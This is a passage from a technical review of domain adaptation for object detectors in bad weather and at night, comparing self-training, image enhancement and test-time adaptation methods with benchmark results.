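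On KITTI, where the teacher missed only 23%, average precision rose for the two rarest classes, from 22.9 to 25.1 on seated people and from 43.6 to 47.6 on trams. Rare classes can also improve in artificial fog. In the comparison Cai's team compiled, a source-free method called DRU raised AP50 from 13.0 to 26.2 on trucks and from 6.5 to 34.1 on trains.

So self-training does not always suppress rare objects. The risk is greatest when the teacher initially detects them poorly, which is most likely at night. The unadapted detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost most of their AP50 after dark on the few trucks in the images.

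### Thresholds, weights and extra examples

An obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for classes in which the detector is less confident. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, did this for drone pictures with artificial haze. They computed a target threshold for each class from the scores of its pseudo-labels,

target = 0.5 × √(mean score) − 0.2 × variance

and moved the actual threshold towards it as training went on. A class with a mean score of 0.81 and a variance of 0.01 gets a target of about 0.45. One with a mean of 0.36 and a variance of 0.05 gets 0.29, and so keeps many boxes that a shared threshold would remove. Compared with a fixed threshold, this raised mAP50 from 65.4 to 66.9. When boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 0.75, average precision on buses rose from 49.3 to 55.1, but on trucks, the hardest class, it only went from 25.7 to 26.1.

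Other results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of setting class thresholds using human labels on 5% of the target images. Across four source-free methods in artificial fog, the effect on mAP50 ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. With the strongest method, one way of setting the thresholds raised AP50 on trucks by 1.6 and the other lowered it by 1.4. Kassem Sbeyti's team tried class-specific weighting in the filter and saw no direct gain.

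Better labels may not produce a better detector. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, adapted a detector from photographs to comics and refreshed its pseudo-labels during training. The labels improved markedly, yet mAP fell from 46.5 to 46.1. Most of the correct labels were for objects the detector already handled well, so it had little left to learn from them.

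Restoring rejected boxes as full labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhang's team trained a small scorer to recognise objects that the teacher had found but the threshold had removed, and added those boxes to the pseudo-labels. With the strongest method, AP50 on trains fell from 49.4 to 20.4. A milder version trained the student only to recognise that some object was there, without specifying its class or box, and AP50 on trains was 49.8. The recovered boxes were evidently reliable enough to show that a region was not background, but not to serve as full labels.

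Soft labels extend this idea by giving doubtful boxes less weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the loss on each pseudo-label by the teacher's confidence in it. They also keep the most doubtful boxes but give them a weight of zero, which they call zero-gating. A student prediction that matches such a box adds nothing to the loss, so the region no longer counts as background. On pictures of sorted waste, the two changes together raised average precision from 48.9 to 50.5. Fu's team also gives doubtful boxes less weight when training the teacher to place boxes, because false pseudo-labels with low confidence pile up late in training.

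Re-weighting goes further by giving more weight to pictures with rare classes. In the BDD100K experiment of Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, the student's average precision fell in all nine classes with re-weighting, including by 0.8 on motorcycles and 1.6 on bicycles. They attribute this to label errors, which re-weighting ignores. If a picture has a wrong motorcycle label, re-weighting makes the mistake count for more.

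Rare-class augmentation is safer because it starts from human labels. The same team cut rare objects out of the labelled pictures, enlarged them and pasted them side by side into collages. The student gained 0.9 on motorcycles, 1.2 on riders and 0.4 on bicycles. In a separate test, they put at least one labelled picture with rare classes in every training batch, and the student gained 1.4 on motorcycles, 0.5 on riders and 0.7 on bicycles. With both methods, bicycles still scored below the teacher's original 9.6. On KITTI, the second method raised trams by 5.0 and seated people by 3.3.

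The team also tried removing whole pictures in which the teacher had probably missed many objects. They scored each picture by dividing the number of boxes above the threshold by the number above 0.1. A picture with three boxes above a threshold of 0.4 and twelve above 0.1 scores 0.25, which suggests that many objects have gone unlabelled. They also added a term to the score that favours pictures with rare classes. A student trained on the higher-scoring half of the pictures beat one trained on all of them.

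Collages and balanced batches both need labelled pictures of the rare class, which a source-free user does not have. A supplier that cannot release its whole training set might still be able to share a few hundred labelled pictures of the vehicles that matter most.

### A large frozen model as the labeller

Lavoie's team achieved much larger gains than any of these remedies by replacing the teacher. Their method, DINO Teacher, uses DINOv2, a vision network that learned general features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. They froze its weights, added a detection head and trained only the head on labelled Cityscapes images. This detector labelled the whole target set once, and an ordinary small student trained on those labels. A smaller DINOv2 network also guided the student's features during training. Neither DINOv2 network is part of the fielded detector.

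In adaptation from Cityscapes to daytime BDD100K, changing only the labeller raised the student's mAP50 from 35.3 to 47.8. DINO Teacher did especially well on the rarer classes, scoring 44.3 on trucks, 45.9 on buses and 38.3 on motorcycles, against 31.4, 34.6 and 28.2 for the best earlier method in each class. Using a labeller with 86 million parameters instead of 1.1 billion lowered the student's overall score only to 46.0.

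The team also adapted detectors to the four conditions in ACDC. In the table, Adaptive Teacher is an earlier method that combines the teacher-student loop with adversarial alignment, and the last row shows results with human labels for both domains. Scores are mAP50.

| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 61.2 | 37.0 | 46.3 | 19.7 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 62.2 | 37.0 | 55.2 | 29.5 |
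| DINO Teacher | 68.6 | 39.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 |
| Human labels | 70.3 | 44.0 | 57.5 | 37.2 |

At night, DINO Teacher came within a point of training with human labels. In rain, the ordinary loop gained nothing and the better labeller added only two points. These tests were small, with 400 training pictures and about 100 test pictures for each condition. DINO Teacher also did well at night in a larger test, which used 18,310 unlabelled night pictures from BDD100K to adapt a detector trained on sunny days. The detector reached 44.1 with DINO Teacher and 34.9 with Adaptive Teacher.

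The labeller's head needs labelled source pictures, so DINO Teacher is not source-free. A supplier could get round this by training the labeller and delivering it with the detector. Cai and colleagues instead feed DINOv2's features into the detector while it adapts, without source pictures, and then train an ordinary detector from the result. It scored 46.9 in artificial fog, compared with 39.6 for the plain loop.

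A large model may not recognise a particular military vehicle. Yang's team tested SAM 3, a large model that finds objects from a text prompt, on six specialised datasets. Without any training on them, its average precision was 14.9 overall and 0.1 on X-ray pictures. After training on labels for about 5% of the pictures, it averaged 53.2. Even then, its labels did not always help. On the X-ray pictures, the largest student model scored 73.0 with the few human labels alone and 69.8 with SAM 3's labels added.

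Deshmukh and colleagues warn that a large model's training data may include few examples of rare weather, places and sensors, which makes the model's guidance less reliable in those conditions. DINO Teacher has an advantage over an untrained SAM 3 here because its head learns the classes from the user's own labels. But Lavoie's team tested DINO Teacher only on ordinary road traffic.

### What the average hides

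Two methods with the same mAP50 can differ greatly on the class a user cares about. In the fog comparison from Cai's team, two source-free methods built on Faster R-CNN, PETS and LODS, scored 35.9 and 35.8. PETS did better than LODS on cars (56.3 to 48.8) but worse on trucks (19.3 to 27.3) and trains (5.5 to 19.6). Similarly, DINO Teacher had a mean of about 39 in rain but scored below 8 on riders in all three runs.

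If one of eight classes falls from 40 to zero, that takes five points off the mean. But the mean still goes up if the other seven each gain six points.

The mean can only show a loss in a class that the dataset has. Cityscapes has eight classes: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Ambulances have no class of their own, so a detector could stop finding them altogether and the score for the larger class that contains them would hardly change. The same would be true of a particular type of armoured vehicle within a general "military vehicle" class.

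Even a separate AP50 for ambulances might not reveal the problem, because AP50 depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example, every ambulance loses confidence, but the clear ones still score above the dim ones. If no false ambulance box comes to score higher than a real one, AP50 does not change. An operator whose screen shows only boxes scoring above 0.8 would go from seeing ten ambulances before self-training to seeing none after two rounds.

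A more useful test counts how many of the important vehicles the detector finds before and after adaptation, at the threshold the operator will use. This needs more labelled pictures of those vehicles in the target conditions than most test sets contain. ACDC's fog pictures have so few buses that DINO Teacher's AP50 for buses was 76, 89 and 100 in three runs of the same method. A detector that finds all 20 ambulances in a test set could still be missing up to 14% of ambulances in general, at the usual 95% confidence level.

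## Brightening or dehazing the image before detection

Translation, alignment and self-training all change the detector's weights. A team can instead leave the detector unchanged and put an image enhancer in front of it to brighten night images or remove fog.

Engineers can add an image enhancer without retraining the detector. They can test it on its own and switch it off in good weather, and anyone watching the video gets a clearer picture. An enhancer can also help a detector that has never trained on its output. *PhysDNet* (2026) reports a test of an unmodified YOLOv8 on driving images with heavy artificial fog, equivalent to a visibility of about 50 metres. The best dehazer recovered 3.1 of the roughly 5.7 percentage points of accuracy lost to the fog, or 55%.

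### How enhancers work

Many brightening methods use Retinex theory, which treats an image as reflectance multiplied by illumination. Reflectance belongs to the surfaces in the scene, so a white van reflects more light than the road at any hour. Illumination is the light that falls on them. If a network can estimate the illumination x at each pixel, dividing by it leaves something close to a daylight picture:

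I = R × x, so R = I ÷ x

Here I is the recorded pixel, x is the illumination and R is the enhanced pixel. A pixel with a brightness of 20 becomes 200 where the illumination is 0.1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WTEFNet*, warn that a poor estimate of x makes the result too dark or too bright. City streets make this harder because headlights and street lamps overexpose parts of the picture.

Other methods learn a brightening curve. Zero-DCE, from 2020, applies the step v → v + a × v × (1 − v) several times to each pixel value v between 0 and 1. A neural network predicts the value of a. With a at 1, a dark pixel of 0.1 rises to 0.19, then 0.34, then 0.57, while a bright pixel cannot exceed 1. Zero-DCE doesn't need matching dark and bright pictures for training.

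Restoration networks, such as SNR-Aware and Retinexformer, usually learn from paired images to turn a dark picture into its bright counterpart, and can also remove noise and correct colours. Most available pairs show still scenes photographed at two exposures, because traffic would move between the two shots.

Dehazers can reverse the fog formula that Sakaridis and colleagues used to make Foggy Cityscapes. A dehazer estimates the transmission t and the airlight L, then computes R = (I − L × (1 − t)) ÷ t. In the earlier example, a car and a wall 100 metres away differed in brightness by 70 in clear air and by 9 in fog. Dividing by t, which was 0.135, brings the difference back to about 70, but it also turns a sensor error of 2 into an error of 15.

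### Why a better-looking picture may not help

Brightening an image also amplifies its noise. Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP-Driven Data Modeling*, describe read noise, which comes from the electronics, and shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons. Shot noise grows with the square root of the number of photons. Suppose that at night a pixel on a pedestrian's coat collects 25 photons on average and a pixel on the wall behind collects 16. The difference is 9 and the shot noise is 4 to 5. With 100 times as much light, the difference would be 900 and the shot noise only 40 to 50. Multiplying the night image's pixel values by 100 also gives a difference of 900, but it raises the shot noise to 400 to 500.

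An enhancer that smooths away noise may also remove texture and edges. *Thresholded Cross-Attention for Reliable Intensity-Chromaticity Fusion in Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) lists shifted colours, oversmoothed structures and amplified noise as reasons a brighter picture may still be poor for recognition. Enhancement can also cause false detections. In an example from *Towards Perfection* (2025), a YOLOv7 detector labelled a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after three different enhancers had processed the picture. An operator who sees only the enhanced picture may make the same mistake, so it would be sensible to show the original as well.

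Information theory puts a limit on what any enhancer can do. Let y be the class of an object, x the picture and z the enhanced picture. The data processing inequality states that

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I(x; y), the mutual information, measures how much the picture reveals about the class. Enhancement can't add to it, so a perfect classifier would gain nothing. But *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) shows that processing can still help practical classifiers, which learn from a limited number of examples. A detector trained on clear days uses the information in a night picture badly, so an enhancer may help by putting that information into a form the detector can use.

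No processing can restore an object whose signal never reached the sensor, which is the main argument for thermal cameras. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AMIEOD* that many pedestrians in M3FD, a dataset of paired visible and infrared images, stand out in the infrared images but barely appear in the visible ones.

Enhanced night pictures have leftover noise, odd colours and smooth patches that are new to a detector trained on clear days. Training the detector on enhanced pictures should reduce this mismatch. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) found that the choice of dehazer mattered much less in drone footage after such training.

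Developers usually judge enhancers by picture quality. PSNR measures how close the enhanced pixels are to those of a clean reference picture, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Both average over the whole picture, so a distant pedestrian hardly affects them. *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond* (2018) observed that higher dehazing quality often does not come with higher detection accuracy. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) also found that PSNR and SSIM poorly predict how much a dehazer helps a detector.

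### The same road by day and at night

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, tested six enhancers on real roads. They sent an automated car around a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China, once by day and once at night on each route. The car used a detailed 3D map to follow the same path both times, at about nine miles an hour. Software then paired day and night pictures taken within five centimetres of each other. Four people removed pairs in which something had moved or the alignment was poor, leaving 9,538.

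The team ran two versions of YOLOv11 on the night pictures. One was trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The other was also trained on daytime pictures from the test field. The table gives AP50 for cars, the only labeled class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Enhancer | COCO detector | Detector tuned on the site by day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
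| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

With the COCO detector, only SNR-Aware raised AP50, and the other five enhancers lowered it. Retinexformer and LLFormer roughly halved it, even though both had been trained on pairs of day and night pictures from the same site. Retinexformer had also brought the night pictures much closer to the matching day pictures, raising PSNR from 6.6 to 23.7 decibels.

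Scores from MUSIQ, a network that rates image quality without a reference image, were a better warning. The raw night pictures scored 48, compared with 33 after enhancement by Retinexformer, 27 by LLFormer and 58 by SNR-Aware. But the highest score, 65, went to pictures from ControlNet, a diffusion-based enhancer that sometimes added false detail and that the team left out of the detection test.

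Lower resolution may explain some of the losses. The team shrank the images from 2,448 × 2,048 pixels to 512 × 512 for the picture-quality tests. If the enhancers also worked at that size in the detection test while the raw images stayed large, the detector had far less detail to work with in the enhanced images. The team does not report whether this was the case.

The second detector shows that an enhancer can help when its output matches the detector's training pictures. Tuning this detector on daytime pictures from the site lowered its AP50 at night from 0.316 to 0.166. SNR-Aware had learned to turn night pictures of the same site into day pictures like those used for tuning, and enhancing the night pictures with it raised the tuned detector's AP50 to 0.550.

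That figure probably overstates the benefit elsewhere. The team split the pictures at random within each sequence, with 5,906 pairs for training and 3,632 for testing. The camera moved at nine miles an hour and took six pictures a second at night, so successive night pictures were about 70 centimetres apart and many test pictures are nearly identical to training pictures. The other cars were also parked in the same places by day and at night. An enhancer could therefore learn what this street and these cars look like in daylight. Testing on a separate route would have ruled that out.

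The pictures in such pairs line up so closely that the boxes from a day picture also fit the night picture. A team with 5,906 aligned pairs could therefore use them more simply, by training the detector directly on labelled night pictures. The study does not compare SNR-Aware with this approach.

On nuScenes, a set of public-road scenes, the gain was much smaller. The team fine-tuned the DarkDriving-trained SNR-Aware model on artificially darkened nuScenes pictures and used it on the front camera only. Average precision for 3D detection at night rose from 0.134 to 0.148. LightTheNight, which had been trained on nuScenes, reached 0.176. A different detector that combined the cameras with radar scored 0.435 on the raw pictures and 0.481 with SNR-Aware.

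### Training the enhancer and detector together

In joint training, the detection loss also adjusts the enhancer, which learns to produce pictures that suit the detector, whether or not they look good to people. In IA-YOLO, for example, a small network is trained to reduce the detector's errors by using a shrunken copy of each picture to set 15 parameters for ordinary filters such as white balance, contrast and tone. Joint training normally requires labelled pictures taken in the dark and usually changes the detector too, so the team loses the benefit of leaving a tested detector untouched.

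Researchers often compare these methods on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs with 12 classes such as cars, people, cats and cups. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a YOLOv3 detector had an mAP50 of 76.5 on the raw photographs. Its score was between 75.7 and 77.1 with four ready-made enhancers. Published joint methods scored between 77.3 and 79.7.

Their own method, AMIEOD, scored 82.1. It trains as follows:

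1. Three enhancers each make a version of the picture, and the detector trains on all three as well as the original.
2. For each picture, the training procedure finds the version with the lowest detection loss and pulls the enhancers' outputs towards it.
3. The enhancers and detector are then frozen, and another network learns to choose the best version of each new picture. This is expert routing.

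The 5.6-point gain over the raw baseline shrank with newer detectors, to 2.7 points on YOLOv5s, 0.5 on YOLOv7 and 1.5 on a version of YOLOv9.

Almost none of the improvement came from enhancing photographs during use. When Huang's team gave the fully trained detector the original dark photographs, it scored 81.9, only 0.2 below the full system. Enhancing every photograph with SCI, a frozen enhancer that was one of the system's three, lowered the score to 79.9. The enhancers had helped mainly as data augmentation, by showing the detector several versions of each training photograph. A developer could remove them before fielding and run the detector at 103 frames per second instead of 70 on the same desktop graphics card.

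Removing noise may matter more than adding brightness. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YOLOv10 on BDD100K's night pictures. It scored an mAP50 of 43.3 alone and between 43.4 and 45.8 with six ready-made enhancers. Their joint system scored 48.9. Its wavelet stage splits the picture into coarse shapes and fine detail so the network can filter noise from each separately. Without that stage the system scored 45.1, though some of the difference may come from the stage's extra layers. In the same comparison, 2PCNet, which adapts a detector from day to night before fielding, scored 46.4. This is higher than YOLOv10 scored with any of the six enhancers, but 2PCNet uses a different detector.

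Routing can also take place inside the detector. In *C2FXNet*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the detector three small expert networks, for fog, darkness and clear weather, which process its internal features instead of the pixels. The system also uses text guidance from a large vision-language model, which describes each picture in phrases such as "an automobile in heavy fog". They trained it on COCO pictures with artificial fog and darkness, then tested it on real photographs. On five ExDark classes it scored 71.1, compared with 69.2 for the same detector without the experts. In real fog it gained 1.7 points, but a version with routing and no text guidance lost 3.1. Since the descriptions name objects, some of the gain may come from the larger model's ability to recognise them.

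Fang and colleagues also list a score of 48.9 for Zero-DCE on ExDark, and present the 22-point gap as an advantage of working on features. But the Zero-DCE system uses a different detector, and detectors without any enhancer ranged from 53.3 to 67.8 in the same table. When Huang's team kept the detector the same, adding Zero-DCE raised the score by 0.6.

The best enhancer on one set of pictures may be mediocre on another. Wang, Long and colleagues enhanced ExDark with 21 methods and fine-tuned a YOLOv5 detector on each result. Scores ranged from 0.582 to 0.751. EnlightenGAN, which had lowered AP50 with both detectors on DarkDriving, came third with 0.739. SNR-Aware, the clear winner on DarkDriving, tied for twelfth with 0.719. The comparison didn't include a detector trained on the unenhanced photographs, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

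### Dehazing pictures that have no haze

An enhancer that always runs also alters good pictures. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) trained two dehazers on Foggy Cityscapes and placed them in front of unmodified YOLO detectors. AOD-Net is an existing method that treats the whole picture. Their own AOD-NetX concentrates on regions where a small, fast detector has already found possible objects. The table shows mean average precision with YOLOv5x.

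| System | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| With AOD-Net | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| With AOD-NetX | 0.490 | 0.615 |

AOD-NetX gave the best result in fog but lowered the detection score by 0.074 on clear pictures. Kumar and Chadha suggest that it was trained mainly on foggy pictures and distorts clear ones. They propose training on both kinds, or estimating the amount of haze first and dehazing only above a threshold.

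Dehazing does not always reduce accuracy on clear images, however. AOD-Net raised accuracy on them by 0.117, and AOD-NetX with a YOLOv8x detector lowered it by only 0.009. AOD-Net's improvement is odd because these images had no fog to remove. It may have increased the contrast in a way that suited the detector, in which case some of its gain in fog could have the same cause.

Another way to avoid damage is to adjust the dehazing to the density of the fog. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) does this and reports a mean average precision of 0.57 on RTTS, a set of real foggy photographs. However, in tests by Fang's team, a YOLOv11s trained on artificial fog, darkness and clear pictures scored 0.60 on RTTS without a dehazer. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in detector and training.

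Panwar and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in a driving simulator, where they could render the same 666 scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Detectors trained on the foggy images did better than detectors given dehazed ones. The simulated scenes have labels only for four-wheeled vehicles, so the comparison did not test pedestrian detection.

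## Letting the detector adapt while in use

Adapting a detector before fielding works only if somebody has prepared for the conditions, usually by collecting images of them. Test-time adaptation uses the images the detector receives while in use. The best argument for it is that nobody can collect images of every combination of weather, light and sensor in advance. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light and three cameras make 60 combinations, before counting season, terrain or the thickness of the fog. Conditions also change within a single mission. An uncrewed aircraft may take off in clear air at dusk, fly through fog and return in the dark, and a detector adapted to fog would suit only the middle of that flight. Militaries also often cannot film in advance in the places where the detector will have to work.

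*Exploring Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection in Continually Changing Environments* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The detector processes each image with its current weights and outputs the resulting boxes. The software then uses the same image to update the weights, which can help only with later images. No labels are available at any point, so each method needs a substitute for them.

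### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The smallest change is to batch normalisation, a step that follows the filtering layers in many detectors. A filtering layer produces many channels, each of which maps how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears across the image. Batch normalisation puts each channel on a standard scale:

ẑ = (z − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε), and output = γ × ẑ + β

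Here z is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weights γ and β are learned in training. A fielded detector normally uses the μ and σ² computed from its training images, but this kind of adaptation recomputes them from the incoming images.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and the edge of a car produces a value of 18. Normalisation turns this into (18 − 10) ÷ 4 = 2, a strong signal. Fog lowers the mean to 6, the standard deviation to 2 and the value at the car's edge to 10. Normalising with the clear-weather statistics now gives the edge a value of (10 − 10) ÷ 4 = 0, the same as an average patch of road on a clear day, while using the fog statistics gives (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2, as before.

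However, the new statistics depend on the objects in the images as well as the weather. If a lorry with strong edges fills much of the next image, the mean might rise to 9 and the standard deviation to 3. The same car edge in the same fog would then get only 0.33. A large, varied batch of images would even this out, but a few consecutive video frames do not.

In *Efficient Test-time Adaptive Object Detection via Sensitivity-Guided Pruning* (2025), Wang, Fu and colleagues tested DUA, a method that continually updates these statistics. DUA slightly lowered a Faster R-CNN's average score on ACDC's real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night, from 22.0 to 21.1.

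### Making predictions more confident

Entropy minimisation also trains a few of the weights. Tent, a widely used version, trains only γ and β. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. For a detector with N candidate boxes, Belal, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *VLOD-TTA*, write the loss as

L = (1/N) × Σ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The first sum runs over the boxes and the second over the classes. A box with a probability of 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "dog" has an entropy of 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, so training to reduce the loss makes predictions more confident.

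The derivative shows which class benefits. With two classes, let s be the raw score for "person" minus the raw score for "dog", and p the probability of "person". Then

dH/ds = −s × p × (1 − p)

If "person" is ahead, s is positive and the derivative is negative, so raising s lowers the entropy. If "dog" is ahead, lowering s lowers the entropy. Either way, training widens the existing lead. This helps if the leading class is usually right, but it also makes the detector more confident in its mistakes.

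### Why detection is harder than classification

Researchers first used these methods on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector evaluates many candidate boxes per image, about 8,400 for YOLO-World and 900 for Grounding DINO, according to Belal and colleagues. If 100 of the 8,400 boxes overlap real objects, the other 8,300 cover background and dominate the average entropy.

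In the loss above, the probabilities cover only the named object classes, so reducing the entropy of a box on empty road pushes it towards "car" or "person". Faster R-CNN does have a background class, so if a dim pedestrian scores 0.55 for background and 0.45 for "person", reducing the entropy pushes it further towards background. Entropy also does not measure whether a box is in the right place.

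Tent needs large batches of varied images, which classifiers can often be given. A camera on a vehicle delivers large images one after another, so Cao and colleagues use batches of one, as does Belal's team, and Wang and colleagues use batches of four. Even a batch of 16 covers only 1.6 seconds of video at ten frames per second, and probably shows the same street throughout.

*Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows how badly the simple methods can do. It compares methods on Pascal-C, a set of nearly 5,000 everyday photographs with 20 classes of object. Software adds 15 kinds of corruption to the photographs, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy compression. The table gives AP50 for a Faster R-CNN.

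| Adaptation | Average of 15 | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 64.2 | 38.2 |
| New normalisation statistics | 15.0 | 35.3 | 19.1 |
| Entropy minimisation (Tent) | 8.3 | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| Teacher and student | 39.3 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Teacher and student with feature alignment (STFAR) | 45.2 | 68.3 | 51.4 |

Re-estimating the statistics cut the average score by half, and Tent cut it by almost three quarters. Both did worse than no adaptation on all 15 corruptions.

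Entropy minimisation can work under other conditions. When Belal's team used it with YOLO-World on Pascal-C, AP50 rose from 34.0 to 37.7. They updated small added modules once for each image and then reset them, so a mistake on one image could not affect the next. That may explain the better result, although the detector was also different. On BDD100K's real driving scenes, the same approach lowered AP50 from 22.0 to 21.7.

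VLOD-TTA groups overlapping boxes that have the same predicted class, then weights each box by the size of its group raised to the power 1.1, so boxes that agree with more of their neighbours count for more. In one example from the paper, 167 boxes are weakly predicted to be a person and 45 to be a dog that is not there. Plain entropy minimisation raised both scores and produced a false dog. The weighting increased the total influence of the person's group from about four times that of the dog's to about 16 times, and the detector reported only the person. On paintings, clip art and comics, the weighting alone scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than plain entropy minimisation.

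A distant vehicle covers few pixels and has few overlapping boxes, so the weighting may help little in detecting it. Belal and colleagues give this as the likely reason that AP50 with YOLO-World rose only from 31.0 to 31.8 on Cityscapes.

### A teacher and student during use

The teacher and student loop described earlier can also run while the detector is in use, and it was the only approach in the table that helped. When run this way, it processes images in the order the camera delivers them and, like the source-free version, has no human labels.

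When the weather keeps changing, the detector can also forget what it learned in training. Cao and colleagues designed AMROD for this situation. It makes four additions to the loop:

- *Class thresholds.* Each class has its own pseudo-label threshold, which follows its recent scores, much as in the drone study with artificial haze.
- *Skipped updates.* The software compares the mean score on each image with its running average. If the two differ too much, it doesn't train on that image.
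- *Partial resets.* After each update, some weights return to their original values. The software squares each weight's gradient, multiplies the result by a random number between 0 and 1, and resets the weights with the lowest results. Weights that matter for the current conditions have large gradients and usually survive.
- *Object comparison.* An extra loss trains the student to represent an object in the heavily altered image as the teacher represents it in the lightly altered one.

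The AMROD experiments used a Faster R-CNN and Cityscapes-C, which adds computer-generated corruption to clear Cityscapes images. The detector went through fog, motion blur, snow, brightness changes and defocus in that order, ten times. It averaged 16.4 without adaptation, 25.9 with a basic teacher and student, and 29.2 with AMROD. The basic teacher and student therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Skipping a fifth of the updates did not lower the score.

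On ACDC's real images, the score improved most at night, rising from 18.7 to 25.4 after ten rounds, compared with a rise from 52.3 to 53.5 in fog.

### Switching off channels and adding modules

Some channels that help in clear weather do harm in bad weather. Wang and colleagues removed channels from a detector one at a time and found some whose removal lowered its score on clean images but raised it on corrupted ones. Their method tries to find such channels during use:

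1. Before fielding, engineers store the average features that each channel produces on the training images.
2. In the field, the software measures how far each channel's features have moved from that average, both across the image and inside likely objects. This distance is the channel's sensitivity, ω.
3. The training loss includes the term λ × Σ ω × |γ|, which shrinks the scaling weight γ fastest in the most sensitive channels. A channel switches off when its γ falls below 0.05.
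4. Once a tenth of the channels are off, this pressure stops. Each of these channels then has a 1% chance of returning at every step, in case it has become useful again.

The rest of the loss pulls the detector's features back towards the stored averages. This alignment accounts for most of the improvement. On corrupted Cityscapes images, it raised the average score from 4.5 to 10.9 on its own, and the full method reached 11.4. Pruning all channels by the same rule, whatever their sensitivity, lowered the score to 8.8. Pruning is useful mainly because it saves computation.

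Adapters instead add small trainable layers alongside the existing ones. Song and colleagues argue that adapters can correct a slightly distorted channel, but that a badly corrupted one is better switched off. Their method, CD-Buffer, measures how far each channel has moved from the stored training features, suppresses the channels that have moved furthest, and gives those same channels the strongest correction from the adapters.

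Tests in artificial fog on KITTI fit this argument, although the effects are small. With visibility of 30 metres, CD-Buffer scored 33.1. Removing the suppression lowered the score by 1.2 points, while removing the adapters lowered it by only 0.1. At 150 metres, removing the adapters had the larger effect, lowering the score by 2.6 points compared with 0.5 for the suppression. Either half alone therefore gives most of the benefit. In artificial fog on Cityscapes, training only the batch-normalisation layers scored 8.7, worse than the 11.9 without adaptation. Adapters and the sensitivity term raised the score to 18.7, and the complete method reached 19.1.

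CD-Buffer also raised scores in all four of ACDC's real conditions: from 16.5 to 24.5 in fog, from 11.0 to 15.4 in snow, from 7.8 to 13.7 in rain, and from 4.8 to 8.9 at night, which is still too low to be useful. Two earlier adapter methods did better in snow, scoring about 17. A lighter version of CD-Buffer, which changes only the first of the four stages in the detector's main network, averaged 16.1 over the four conditions, compared with 15.6 for the full version.

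### Adjusting prompts and cached examples

Vision-language detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World learn from very large collections of images with text, and detect whatever classes the user names. They often need less adaptation. On Pascal-C, replacing Faster R-CNN with an unadapted Grounding DINO gave a score of 44.8, almost the same as that of the best adapted Faster R-CNN.

Gao and colleagues adapt Grounding DINO by training only prompts, which are extra numbers fed in alongside the normal input, and leave its main weights unchanged. One set of prompts adjusts the encoded class names, and ten more prompts enter each layer that processes the image. The prompts total about 79,000 numbers, compared with 165 million weights in the detector. A teacher model and a student model each have their own copy of the prompts.

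The starting values of the image prompts matter a great deal. Training only these prompts without a suitable starting point lowered the average score to 41.4, and to 0.1 on images with one type of noise. Starting them from the average features of the first image raised the average to 53.4.

Gao's method also stores up to 20 confidently detected objects of each class. It raises the scores of new boxes that resemble the stored objects, and pastes those objects into images in which the teacher found nothing to label. The complete method reached 56.2, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary teacher-student method that trained all the weights.

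This improvement was smaller for weather. On simulated snow, frost and fog, the average rose by 4.4 points, from 66.6 to 71.0, compared with 11.4 points over all corruptions. The largest gain, from 10.3 to 42.8, was on coarsely pixelated images. Pascal-C has no night images.

The starting score is also uncertain. *Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grounding DINO, with the same type of image network, scored 36.0 on Pascal-C without adaptation, rather than 44.8. The two studies' adapted scores are therefore not comparable.

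VLOD-TTA combines its weighted entropy with prompt selection. A language model writes 16 descriptions of each class, such as "a road bike" and "a parked bicycle", and the software keeps the quarter that best match the image. On ExDark's real low-light photographs, the full method raised AP50 from 64.7 to 67.4 with YOLO-World and from 66.2 to 68.9 with Grounding DINO. VLOD-TTA also trains small adapters but resets them to their original values after every image, so bad updates can't accumulate, though it also can't build on earlier images.

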